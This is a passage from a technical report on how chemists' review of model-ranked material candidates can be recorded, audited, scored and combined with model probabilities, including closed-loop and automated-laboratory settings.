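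Privacy rules prevent MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so the public doesn't know exactly what went wrong. But MIT doesn't trust where the data came from, so other researchers can't reanalyse it to salvage part of the result, as they might if the study had used real data badly. It therefore makes no sense to treat the numbers as roughly right or even as weak evidence.

The claim about judgement is plausible, and skilled reviewers may well get more from an AI tool, but the withdrawn paper is not evidence either way. Acemoglu and Autor noted that other work on AI and science already discusses the paper extensively, so it is worth checking whether similar claims elsewhere rest on it.

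### What chemists know that the tests leave out

The experiments on habit and disagreement can make experts look worse than they are. Asking people to judge a list of formulas or drawings tests whether they recognise certain patterns or share one another's taste, but it leaves out much of what a chemist brings to a real review.

Equipment is the clearest example. The expert working with Prein and colleagues rejected BaTe₂O because of the combination of its oxidation states and an oxygen-filled furnace. An expert can't use that knowledge in a quiz that shows only the formula. The disagreement over feasibility in Kim's study may have a similar cause, because eight scientists from three institutions might each have pictured a different laboratory.

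Chemists also remember failures that were never published. Models trained on the literature miss most of these, as members of Jia's team note in *Rolling the dice again*, a look back at their study. A chemist who has spent months on a type of compound may know several ways it goes wrong.

An expert may also care about a different question from the one in the test. For example, in a quiz on which family of lithium conductors was most stable, an expert's choice of iodine to test an idea about ion sizes would have looked arbitrary.

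Kutchukian and colleagues add that competent chemists can disagree. Several different molecules can lead to a good drug for the same disease, so two chemists may both be right when they pick different starting points, each suited to their own skills. Using only one or two properties may also be reasonable. Simple rules sometimes do better than complicated ones when outcomes are hard to predict, and experts in several fields ignore much of the available information.

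These are good reasons not to dismiss reviewers because of a quiz, but they aren't evidence that reviewers choose well. Two chemists may disagree because there are several good answers, but that is a less convincing explanation when one chemist reverses a third of their own verdicts on a second look.

Remembering failures can also mislead chemists if they tried only a narrow range of conditions. Jia and colleagues trained a model on the students' reactions, including failures, but it was still too pessimistic because the students had varied the conditions so little. For example, a chemist who remembers that an amine never works may have tried it only at pH 8.

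## Recording expert verdicts and combining them with the model's score

A team that writes down its reviewers' predictions before each experiment can find out how often they are right, and then work out how far a verdict should change the model's estimate. Without a written record, a chemist who remembers that a reaction failed may have forgotten the conditions, and probably can't say how likely success seemed beforehand.

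### What to write down

*The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed record of expert review, although this review took place after the experiments. The A-Lab ran 1,035 reactions, one for every possible pair of 46 common ingredients. Software analysed the diffraction patterns, and people checked the results. For each analysis, the dataset stores whether a reviewer accepted it, the reviewer's identifier, and every quality score it received from people, from 1 (excellent) to 3 (poor). Two experts scored each pattern independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

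The format stores one reviewer's identifier beside a list of scores from several people, so a reader can't tell from those fields who gave which score. The review entry also has no place for reviewers to give their reasons.

Review before an experiment needs a fuller record, because the reviewer is making a prediction. The form below was compiled for this report, and none of the campaigns described earlier kept a record like it. Its entries are invented for the lithium oxide that is 30 meV per atom above the hull.

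| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Lithium oxide 0412, structure file version 2 |
| Model | Ranking model 3.1, estimated chance of success 20% |
| Reviewer | Number 7, solid-state chemist |
| What the reviewer saw first | Structure, energy above the hull and proposed recipe, but not the model's estimate |
| What counts as success | At least half the powder is the target, within two attempts |
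| Chance of success before seeing the model's estimate | 35% |
| Confidence | Could reasonably be anywhere from 15% to 55% |
| Separate verdicts | Plausible: yes. New: probably. Makeable here: yes. Affordable: yes. Worth knowing: yes |
| Reason | Two known oxides share this framework. The main risk is losing lithium in the furnace |
| Hazard veto | None |
| Time spent | 11 minutes |
| Chance of success after seeing the model's estimate | 30% |
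| Final verdict | Accept |
| Later result | First attempt 20% target, second attempt 62%. Success, but nobody has yet checked whether the two other metals are ordered |

The team has to define success before reviewers estimate its probability. Otherwise, one reviewer might estimate the chance of a pure powder and another the chance of any trace of the target, and their numbers would not be comparable. Walters and colleagues classify their reactions as unreacted, transformed, partially reacted or completely reacted, and they advise anyone who needs a yes-or-no label to decide explicitly where the partial reactions belong.

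The team should also lock the first estimate once the reviewer submits it. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule that would require AI systems to register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any test, so that nobody could quietly adjust the prediction to fit the result.

Reviewers have to record their estimates before they see the model's, because people move towards a number they have seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this with pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without an AI's suggestion. In a statistical analysis of 560 estimates, the pathologist's independent estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the AI-aided answer and the AI's suggestion had a weight of 0.44, so the aided answer was typically almost halfway between the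 two. This happened whether or not the AI's suggestion was an improvement.

The record should also allow results to be revised. The A-Lab team reclassified four of its 40 reported successes as inconclusive more than two years after publication. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The lithium oxide has reached only the second stage, because nobody has measured how well it conducts.

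A form this long would be a burden in a fast review. The chemists who voted on OLED molecules spent less than two and a half minutes on each. Software can fill in the candidate, the model version, what the reviewer saw and the time spent. If reviewers still don't have time for all the remaining fields, the most useful are the first probability, the verdict and any veto.

### The candidates nobody tests

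Even a perfect form for recording expert verdicts will have no experimental results for rejected candidates, because they are never tested. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with small loans. When a loan officer and an AI system disagree about a loan, the lender can check whether the borrower repaid only if the officer approved it.

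More data on accepted candidates doesn't show how many of the rejected ones would have worked. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that decides which items people examine, such as a search for documents in a legal case. Two laboratories could have identical results for every candidate they accepted, even if all the rejected candidates would have failed in one laboratory and worked in the other. Their records would be the same, so no calculation could tell the laboratories apart.

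The remedy is to test some of the rejected candidates, chosen at random. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 225 of 1,000 candidates and rejected 775. Assume that safety vetoes had already removed the hazardous ones. The team draws 78 of the 775 by lot and makes them, and two succeed:

estimated successes lost = 775 × 2/78 ≈ 20

That estimate is very uncertain. An exact calculation of the kind Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe gives a 95% range of 3 to 66. The accepted candidates included 35 successes, so the reviewers may have found from 35% to 92% of the good candidates. The true number lost in this example is 15. An audit of this size would find none of the 15 about one time in five, and that result would still be consistent with as many as 27 lost.

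The audit costs 78,000 units and the review saved 725,000, so the cost is reasonable if the team plans to use the same reviewers again. In a laboratory with only 225 places, the audit would take a third of them, and the laboratory would give up about 12 expected successes to find one or two. It could instead test perhaps ten rejected candidates in each round and combine the results over several rounds.

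Combining rounds works only if the reviewers keep the same standards. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the team to finalize the filter before anyone looks at the audit results. If the reviewers learn from the two successes they missed and become more lenient, the team needs a new random sample to measure the new standard.

Reviewers will probably want to retest the candidates they almost accepted. The team can test a larger share of these, as long as it knows each candidate's chance of selection. For example, it could test 50 of 100 near misses and 28 of the other 675. A success among the near misses would then represent two candidates, and a success among the rest would represent about 24. But if reviewers pick their favourites, nobody can calculate these weights. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) deals with this problem in basketball, where the chance that a referee's call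 appears in the league's published reviews is unknown.

Vetoed candidates must stay out of the random draw. For example, a laboratory that can't contain a toxic gas shouldn't make a material that releases it. The estimate of 20 lost successes therefore doesn't cover vetoes, and nobody may ever know how many vetoed candidates would have worked.

Doctors face a similar gap when a treatment decision prevents them from learning whether a patient would otherwise have recovered. For those patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. A second safety specialist could similarly review a sample of vetoes on paper, but the team should record that judgment as an opinion, not an experimental result.

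#### Comparing two ways of reviewing

A laboratory can compare two ways of reviewing without testing any rejected candidates. To find out whether seeing the model's estimate helps reviewers, it can divide the 1,000 candidates at random into two halves and hide the estimate for one half. Each half should contain about the same number of good candidates. If the reviewers accept 20 good candidates when the estimate is hidden and 15 when it is visible, they rejected about five more good candidates when they could see it, and the team can calculate this difference without knowing how many good candidates there were.

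D'Amour describes a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that this kind of difference can be measured even though the outcomes of rejected cases are missing. With numbers this small, a gap of five could easily be luck, so a laboratory would need to collect results over many rounds.

Comparing the reviewers with the model working alone is harder, because the laboratory has no results for candidates that the model would have accepted but the reviewers rejected. If the model's top 225 and the reviewers' 225 have 100 candidates in common, the model's other 125 are untested. To make this comparison, the laboratory should draw its audit from those 125 rather than from all 775 rejected candidates.

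### What happened to recorded failures

A false acceptance does produce a result, but laboratories often leave it unpublished. The best-known demonstration of the value of such results came from a group at Haverford College. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016) trained a model to predict whether a set of ingredients would form crystals of amine-templated metal oxides. The data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, and the team had to copy the failures out of unpublished notes, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016).

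The team then tested the model on new amines. ChemistryViews reports that the reactions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. This doesn't show how much training on failed reactions helped, because the comparison is with chemists rather than with a model trained without those failures.

Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the Haverford team put its database online and hoped other chemists would add their own failures. Ten years later, published datasets still rarely include failed experiments, according to the January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering*. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026) examines two standard syntheses, for gold nanoparticles and thin layers of molybdenum disulfide,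 and calls for researchers to disclose their unsuccessful results.

Automated laboratories make failures easier to record because software logs each step. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, proposes that these laboratories store failed trials alongside successes and use both to plan the next experiments, without waiting for a paper. Walters and colleagues do much of this in *The Precursor Genome*. They held each sample at its top temperature for only an hour, partly to capture reactions that were slow or didn't happen. They recorded samples that turned into a liquid or a clay-like mass that the robots couldn't handle. They also listed six ingredients they had dropped for absorbing water or being unsafe to handle.

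This dataset also largely avoids the selective labels problem. People chose the 46 ingredients, but the laboratory then tested every pair, so no chemist decided which combinations looked promising. Few laboratories have the resources to test every candidate on a shortlist, so a random audit is more practical.

### Scoring a reviewer

A team can't tell from one result whether a probability was reasonable. The chemist gave the lithium oxide a 35% chance and it succeeded, but about 35% of the candidates given that chance by a well-calibrated reviewer should succeed. The team can check a reviewer's calibration by comparing the predicted probabilities with the success rates over many candidates.

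The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from the results:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the reviewer gave candidate i, yᵢ is 1 if the candidate succeeded and 0 if it failed, and n is the number of candidates. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The lithium oxide adds (0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42 to the sum. Because the errors are squared, reviewers get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

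Suppose four reviewers assess the same 50 candidates, ten of which succeed. Some of the reviewers can pick out a promising group of ten, six of which succeed, compared with only four of the other 40.

| Reviewer | Probability given to the promising ten | Probability given to the other 40 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts well and admits doubt | 60% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Sorts equally well but is always certain | 100% | 0% | 0.16 |
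| Gives every candidate the base rate | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Expects everything to fail | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

The certain reviewer and the base-rate reviewer have the same Brier score, but the certain one is far more useful. The team can correct that reviewer's overconfidence by reading "100%" as 60% and "0%" as 10%. The base-rate reviewer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the team choose between candidates. A team should therefore check calibration and how well a reviewer separates good candidates from bad ones, as well as the Brier score.

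Brier scores are comparable only between reviewers who saw similar candidates. If 5% of the candidates succeeded, a reviewer who gave every one a 5% chance would score about 0.05, which looks much better than any score in the table. A reviewer also needs a long record before a team can say much about calibration, because six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

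Scores are also misleading if they cover only the candidates that passed review. The random audit supplies results for some of the rejected ones. In the earlier example, each audited candidate represents about ten rejected ones, so the team should give its squared error about ten times the weight.

Experts in other fields are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 studies in which specialists gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Fewer than one-third of the specialists gave ranges that matched the true values acceptably well. Nobody has published a comparable figure for chemists reviewing model-ranked materials, but it would be unwise to assume they do better.

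### Combining several reviewers

The simplest way to combine reviewers' verdicts is a majority vote. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, and each accepts 70% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, the majority will accept 78% of the good and 10% of the bad. In a pool of 1,000 candidates with 50 good ones, the majority will accept about 39 good and 99 bad. Precision rises from 16% with one reviewer to 28% with three, and the team loses fewer good candidates. In the SynthNN quiz, the experts' combined answers were also considerably better than the average expert's.

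But a vote discards information about how likely success is. If three chemists each give a candidate a 20% chance of success, they might all vote no because they expect it to fail. The laboratory should still make the candidate if a success is worth 30 times the cost of a test, as in the earlier example. Averaging the chemists' probabilities keeps the 20% estimate, and the team can then apply its own threshold. A hazard veto remains separate from both the vote and the average.

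Performance weighting gives more influence to people who have predicted well. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tests the best-known version, which Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts answer practice questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten. The method multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and gives more weight to experts with a higher product.

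Cooke and colleagues compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 49 studies, which involved 530 experts and 580 practice questions. They set the weights using some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 studies because its ranges were narrower. Its average accuracy score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.50.

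How a team combines the answers matters at least as much as the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, but the average of their middle estimates was 533. Merging all the experts' full ranges of possibilities and taking the middle of the result gave a figure close to 200.

Across the studies, merging the ranges with equal weights made the typical error about 32% smaller than averaging the middle estimates did, and performance weighting made it about 39% smaller. (Cooke and colleagues report these as improvements of 46% and 65% because they divide the old error by the new one.) So most of the gain came from asking for ranges and merging them properly, and performance weighting cut the remaining error by only about 12%.

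None of this evidence comes from choosing materials, and one of the researchers invented the method. Most of it concerns quantities, while a synthesis review often asks a yes-or-no question. The studies averaged about 12 practice questions each. At the earlier precision of 16%, 12 syntheses would include about two successes, far too few to rank reviewers. A laboratory could instead ask reviewers what percentage of the target a past, unpublished synthesis produced. Until it has a good set of such questions, weighting reviewers equally is safer.

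All three methods work better if the reviewers commit to an answer before they talk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI and forecasting, notes that seeing other people's predictions can make a group's opinions less diverse and its combined forecast worse. It adds that a similar effect could occur when many people privately consult the same AI. The OLED team had its chemists vote before they met, which at least gave each of them a chance to form a separate opinion.

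For the same reason, a panel of language models may be less diverse than it looks. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to suggest new hypotheses based on materials papers. Ten suggestions from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models contained only 3.6. The study tested how models propose hypotheses rather than how they judge candidates, but a team should still check how often its models make the same mistakes before counting them as separate reviewers.

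### Updating the model's estimate

The team can use a reviewer's verdict to update the model's probability that a candidate will succeed. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 candidates a 20% chance of success. Then 200 are good and 800 are bad. A reviewer with the accuracy used in earlier examples (s = 0.7 and f = 0.2) accepts 140 of the good candidates and 160 of the bad ones, so an accepted candidate has a 140/300 chance of success, or about 47%. The reviewer rejects 60 good candidates and 640 bad ones, so a rejected candidate has a 60/700 chance, or about 9%.

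The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is how many times as often a reviewer gives it to good candidates as to bad ones. It is s/f = 3.5 for an acceptance, as before, and (1 − s)/(1 − f) = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a rejection. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.875 after an acceptance, or a probability of 47%, and odds of about 0.094 after a rejection, or a probability of 9%.

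For the lithium oxide, the combined estimate is higher than either the model's 20% or the chemist's 35%. This makes sense if the typical candidate has only a 5% chance, because both the model and the chemist rated this one much better than average. If their ratings rest on separate evidence, the two together justify more confidence than either alone.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed this method for image recognition. They first corrected the model's overconfident probabilities, then updated them using each person's label and the error rates of human labels. On one set of images, people were wrong 4.6% of the time, the models 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On a set of distorted images, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%.

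These results look much better than those from the experiments in which people saw an AI's suggestion and made the final decision. One likely reason is that the people in Kerrigan's datasets labelled the images without seeing the models' answers, so their mistakes were fairly independent of the models' mistakes. The images also had known answers, so human error rates were easy to measure, but a materials team can't estimate s without testing some candidates its reviewers rejected.

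#### When the same evidence counts twice

The formula assumes that the share of good candidates that reviewers accept doesn't vary with the model's score, and that the share of bad candidates they accept doesn't either. This may not hold if reviewers have seen the score. Suppose a reviewer accepts every candidate that the model rates at 20% or more. For a candidate rated at 20%, the verdict adds no information and the chance of success is still 20%, but the formula raises it to 47%.

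Hiding the score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the expert and the model may rely on the same facts. If both favor candidates with a low energy above the hull, both will overrate a crystal that is modeled as ordered but is really disordered. Suppose that, among candidates the model rates at 20%, the reviewer accepts 70% of the good ones but half of the bad ones instead of a fifth. Acceptance should then multiply the odds by only 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, which raises the chance of success to 26%.

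More reviewers can make this worse. Two independent acceptances would raise a probability of 20% to 75%, but if the second reviewer only repeats the first, the correct figure is still the 47% that one acceptance gives.

Researchers have long known about this kind of error. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) found that wrongly treating pieces of evidence as independent made the probabilities too extreme. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that Kerrigan's method becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible predictor, because the model's output and the human's label are then no longer independent. A formula that works with today's ranking model could therefore produce overconfident probabilities after the model is upgraded, which is another reason to record the model version.

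The most direct correction is to measure s and f separately for candidates with similar model scores. If the team uses only candidates rated between 15% and 25%, the measured rates already reflect any overlap between the reviewer and the model. But this takes a lot of data. Among 100 such candidates, about 20 would be good, and if the reviewer accepted 14 of those 20, the result would be consistent with a true s from 46% to 88%.

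The team could instead fit a statistical model that learns how much weight to give the score and the verdict. Kerrigan and colleagues found that this sometimes made slightly fewer errors than their formula but needed much more labelled data.

A team with few results can still use the reason on the form to judge how much a rejection should lower the estimate. If a reviewer rejects the lithium oxide because it is 30 meV above the hull, the model's score probably already reflects that figure, and the estimate should hardly change. If the reason is that the only free furnace would boil off the lithium, the score almost certainly doesn't account for it, and the full drop to 9% may be too small.

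## Expert review inside a closed loop

In a closed loop, a reviewer's verdict on one candidate updates the odds for that candidate and can also change what the model proposes next, so a mistake can affect candidates that nobody has reviewed yet. A robotic laboratory may run experiments faster than people can review them.

### Learning what a chemist accepts

IBM built an early system that learns from verdicts. It was for polymers, long chains made by linking small molecules called monomers. Software can propose millions of monomers, but chemists have to review them by hand and select only about a dozen to investigate, according to *Expert-in-the-loop AI for Polymer Discovery* (2020). The company's patent, *Expert-in-the-loop AI for materials discovery* (2024), describes the process:

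1. Software cuts known monomers into fragments and recombines them. Starting from 200 monomers, this gives about 10 million candidates, of which perhaps 10,000 have promising predicted properties.
2. A general score for how easy each molecule is to make sets the initial order, and a chemist sees the top of the list.
3. The chemist accepts or rejects candidates by clicking an arrow.
4. The software turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that records which small groups of atoms it contains. A classifier learns which patterns separate the accepted molecules from the rejected ones.
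5. The classifier scores the candidates again and reorders the list, and the chemist continues from the new top.

The new score is the probability that this chemist would accept the molecule. Once the classifier's confidence is high enough, it can rank new lists for that chemist. Another part of the system finds the fragments that best explain the acceptances and generates new monomers with similar features.

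Suppose a chemist rejects several monomers with long fluorinated chains because the laboratory can't buy the ingredients. After retraining, similar monomers drop down the list, which saves the chemist a lot of time. But the classifier would respond the same way if the chemist just disliked fluorinated chains. Those monomers would then all be near the bottom of a list of 10,000, where the chemist would be unlikely to see one and reconsider. A good laboratory result wouldn't correct the classifier either, because it learns from clicks, not from experiments. The patent acknowledges that the classifier learns the expert's "preference or bias" as well as their knowledge.

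IBM tried the method in a polymer laboratory. The 2020 paper reports that the team evaluated it against polymers the laboratory had already made, and that several new materials had entered experimental development. The team also found that standard scores for ease of synthesis didn't explain the experts' decisions. The chemists may have known things that the scores left out, or they may have decided out of habit. Only experiments on both accepted and rejected monomers could distinguish between these explanations.

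Semiconductor Engineering's *Benefits And Limits Of Using ML For Materials Discovery* describes a similar approach to light-sensitive compounds for making computer chips. A generative model proposed 3,000 candidates, but its training data left out many of the practical limits on such compounds. The team narrowed the list with rules written by experts and with software that learned by observing a person.

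### Comparing measurements in pairs

Instead of accepting or rejecting, people can choose the better of two options, as the Novartis chemists did with molecules. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a score for each option:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Here u is an option's utility, a measure of how strongly people prefer it. When two options have equal utilities, people choose each one half the time. They choose an option 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Software finds the utilities that best fit all the recorded choices, so it can rank A above C even if people have only compared A with B and B with C.

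Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, use these utilities to guide a microscope. Their method, px-BO, is a form of Bayesian optimization, the common closed-loop approach in which a surrogate model and an acquisition function choose each experiment. The microscope measures how a spot on a lead titanate film responds to a changing voltage, producing a set of loop-shaped curves. The researcher wants large loops with little noise. Loop area is easy to compute, but a noisy measurement can also have a large area, so the researcher compares each new set of curves with the best so far and with two earlier ones chosen at random. The updated utilities then help decide where to measure next.

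Over 50 rounds, this requires 150 comparisons, so px-BO lets software vote on the researcher's behalf. The software finds the earlier measurement most similar to the new one and casts the vote that the researcher's past choices suggest for that measurement. Every five or ten rounds, the researcher checks the latest votes and corrects any that are wrong. On average, the researcher corrected 16% to 25% of the software's votes.

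Biswas and colleagues conclude that the method cuts human voting by at least 75%. The saving in time is probably smaller, because the researcher still has to check every vote. Corrections also jumped when the search came across unfamiliar curves. Being least reliable on new results is a serious weakness in a tool for discovery.

The results were encouraging but limited. On one set of measurements, px-BO chose a different spot from the one with the largest calculated area, and the loops there were much cleaner. On another, both methods chose nearly the same spot. The team tested px-BO on simulated images and existing measurements, and has not yet connected it to a live microscope.

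In px-BO, people vote after the measurement, so they do not approve candidates beforehand. A team could use the same formula to rank untested materials, but the utilities would measure how much reviewers liked each material, not how likely it was to work.

### Letting experts choose what the model sees

Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence (ME-AI) uses expert knowledge at an earlier stage, when experts choose the features that describe each material. The model then learns which ones matter. In *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for materials discovery*, Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues applied it to 879 square-net compounds, crystals that contain flat layers of atoms arranged in a square grid. Some of these are topological semimetals, which physicists study for their unusual electronic behaviour. The experts chose 12 features, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model) learned to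 separate the semimetals from ordinary compounds.

One of the useful quantities is a ratio of two distances, which the preprint, *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery* (2023), calls the tolerance factor:

t = d(square net) / d(nearest neighbour outside the net)

A low value means the atoms in the net are close together relative to their distance from the atoms above and below. Another important feature the model identified was hypervalency, in which atoms form more bonds than the usual electron-counting rules allow.

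Experts can bias this method too, because the model can't learn the importance of a property they left out. But another chemist can read a list of 12 features in a minute and suggest a missing one. It would be much harder to find the same omission in thousands of accept and reject clicks.

### Advice that the algorithm can ignore

IBM's classifier learns from verdicts alone. Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, combine verdicts with experimental results but keep a separate model for each. One model predicts the result of an experiment and its uncertainty. The other predicts whether the expert will reject a candidate. Each round goes as follows:

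1. The algorithm finds the ordinary candidate, the one that looks most promising from the measurements alone.
2. It finds an advised candidate by adding a penalty for likely rejection.
3. It keeps the advised candidate only if that candidate could still be the best one and its result is uncertain enough to be worth testing. Otherwise, the laboratory tests the ordinary candidate without asking the expert.
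4. If the algorithm keeps the advised candidate but can't predict the verdict well, it asks the expert. After a rejection, it starts again from step 1. After an acceptance, the laboratory runs the test.
5. If the algorithm can already predict the verdict well, the laboratory tests the advised candidate without asking.

In the version that looks for the lowest result, the advised candidate is the x that minimises

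f_low(x) + λ g_low(x)

Here f_low is the lowest plausible result given the measurements, g_low is the lowest plausible value of the expert's tendency to reject x, and λ sets the weight of the advice. The weight rises when the expert is likely to reject the advised candidate and falls otherwise.

The uncertainty test in step 3 keeps bad advice from controlling the search:

uncertainty(ordinary) ≤ η × uncertainty(advised)

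Xu and colleagues usually set η to 3. Suppose both candidates start with an uncertainty of 0.4, so the advised one passes. After several experiments among the expert's favourites, the uncertainty there falls to 0.1. The ordinary candidate's uncertainty, still 0.4, is now more than 3 × 0.1, so the laboratory tests that candidate instead. If the expert was right, the ordinary candidate will probably be in the same area anyway because of the good results there. If the expert was wrong, the search moves elsewhere.

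#### What the guarantees mean

Xu and colleagues prove two guarantees. The no-harm guarantee limits regret, which is the total amount by which the tested candidates fall short of the best possible one. Even if the expert deliberately gives bad advice, this limit grows at the same rate as it would without an expert. But it is larger by a factor of (2 + η)/4, or 1.25 when η is 3, so bad advice can still waste experiments, especially early on.

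The handover guarantee is that the algorithm asks less and less often as the search goes on. For the kind of model used in the tests, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to

(log T)^(3(d + 1))

where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of variables. With three variables and 200 rounds, this expression is in the hundreds of millions, so the proof says nothing useful about a search of that length. The practical evidence comes from the team's simulations, in which the questions levelled off in most cases.

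#### Four battery experts

The team also tested the algorithm with four battery researchers on finding the most conductive electrolyte mixture. The algorithm took its results from curves the team had fitted to published measurements, so nobody made new mixtures. Each researcher labelled 50 random mixtures in advance, and a model fitted to those labels then simulated the verdicts the algorithm needed.

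Two of the four tasks involved ordinary liquid electrolytes, and the algorithm did better on both than every method it was compared with. In one task, methyl acetate replaced a familiar solvent. None of the experts had worked with it, but they reasoned from similar solvents that the best salt concentration would be about 1.5 moles per litre. The true value was 1.35. The experts' own choices of mixture also beat ordinary Bayesian optimization.

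On the other two tasks, the experts' choices were worse than random. One task used an electrolyte made of a polymer filled with ceramic particles. Most of the experts expected conductivity to rise steadily with the amount of ceramic and to be highest at a medium particle size. In the data, a medium amount of ceramic was best, and smaller particles were always better. The experts knew that particles can clump, but the published experiments had used a milling process that prevented small particles from clumping. The other task used an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid without a solvent. Most of the experts expected steady trends, but the best mixtures were in the middle of the range.

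On these two tasks, the algorithm did about as well as ordinary optimization. Older methods that fixed trust in experts at a high level performed poorly. Another older method, which alternated between the expert's choices and the computer's, performed just as well with the bad advice but improved less with the good advice.

This is good evidence that a search can use experts without depending on them, although it comes from four people and smooth curves with three variables. A shortlist of unrelated crystals would be harder, because a verdict on one may reveal little about the next. Asking experts fewer questions also matters less for batteries than for faster experiments, because each verdict took between a few seconds and several minutes, while building and testing a prototype cell takes at least a week.

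The algorithm can send a candidate to the laboratory without human review, so it isn't suitable for hazard vetoes. The team has to remove hazardous candidates before the search starts.

### Keeping verdicts apart from measurements

A model trained on a reviewer's verdicts learns to predict what that reviewer will accept, so it is dangerous for a team to treat its output as knowledge about materials. A perfect copy of the illustrative reviewer from earlier sections would still accept 190 bad candidates for every 35 good ones. Even 95% agreement between a model and the reviewer wouldn't show that either judged the candidates correctly.

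The worst version of this mistake is to record a rejected candidate as a failed experiment. Suppose a shortlist includes 100 tellurides, 10 of which would work, and a reviewer rejects all of them out of habit. If the team enters 100 failures, the model will learn that tellurides never work and will stop proposing them. The data will then seem to support the reviewer's decision.

The team should instead leave the experimental result blank and store the verdict in its own field. It can then train one model on results and another on verdicts, as Xu and colleagues do. The team still won't know whether the tellurides would have worked, but the results model's predictions for them will be uncertain instead of confidently negative, so the acquisition function may propose one again. Testing a few randomly chosen rejected candidates would provide real data.

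In px-BO, the team can't separate the two completely, because the search is designed to maximise the researcher's preference. But the team can still keep the original curves and record who voted. Another researcher could then vote on the same curves to see whether the search would have gone elsewhere.

### When the laboratory is faster than its reviewers

If a laboratory makes 100 samples a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two people's full-time work. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes an even faster system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take five hours.

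The table compares four ways to approve 100 samples a day. The times are invented but realistic.

| What people approve | Assumption | Time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample | 10 minutes each | 16 hours 40 minutes | The laboratory waits, or reviewers rush |
| Batches of 20 similar samples | 30 minutes per batch | 2 hours 30 minutes | One unusual sample can go unnoticed |
| Exceptions only | Software flags 10 samples, at 10 minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes | Nobody sees a problem that the software misses |
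| Operating limits, in advance | 15 minutes to check the log | 15 minutes | The limits cover only the problems people thought of |

Batches have another drawback in a closed loop, because if people approve 20 samples together, the result of the first can't influence the choice of the other 19. One remedy is to have software propose a varied batch and an expert choose from it, as in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024). Its case studies with human experts were in bioprocessing and reactor design, not new materials.

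For review by exception, the team has to decide what counts as an exception. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) suggests two triggers: high uncertainty in the model, and several candidates that look equally good. A tie is a good time to ask an expert, who can use knowledge the model lacks to choose among candidates that, by the model's estimate, would do about equally well. But neither trigger would catch a prediction that is confident but wrong, such as a crystal that looks stable only because the calculation ignored disorder. A team could add simple triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as an element the laboratory hasn't used before or a temperature above any it has tried.

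Setting limits in advance allows the fastest work and suits a laboratory that runs overnight. Software can also check each experiment against the limits. *The convergent laboratory* describes a shared facility at Carnegie Mellon University that simulates experiments and checks them for hazards before they run. As with the simulated catalyst addition described earlier, the check is only as reliable as the data on the reaction.

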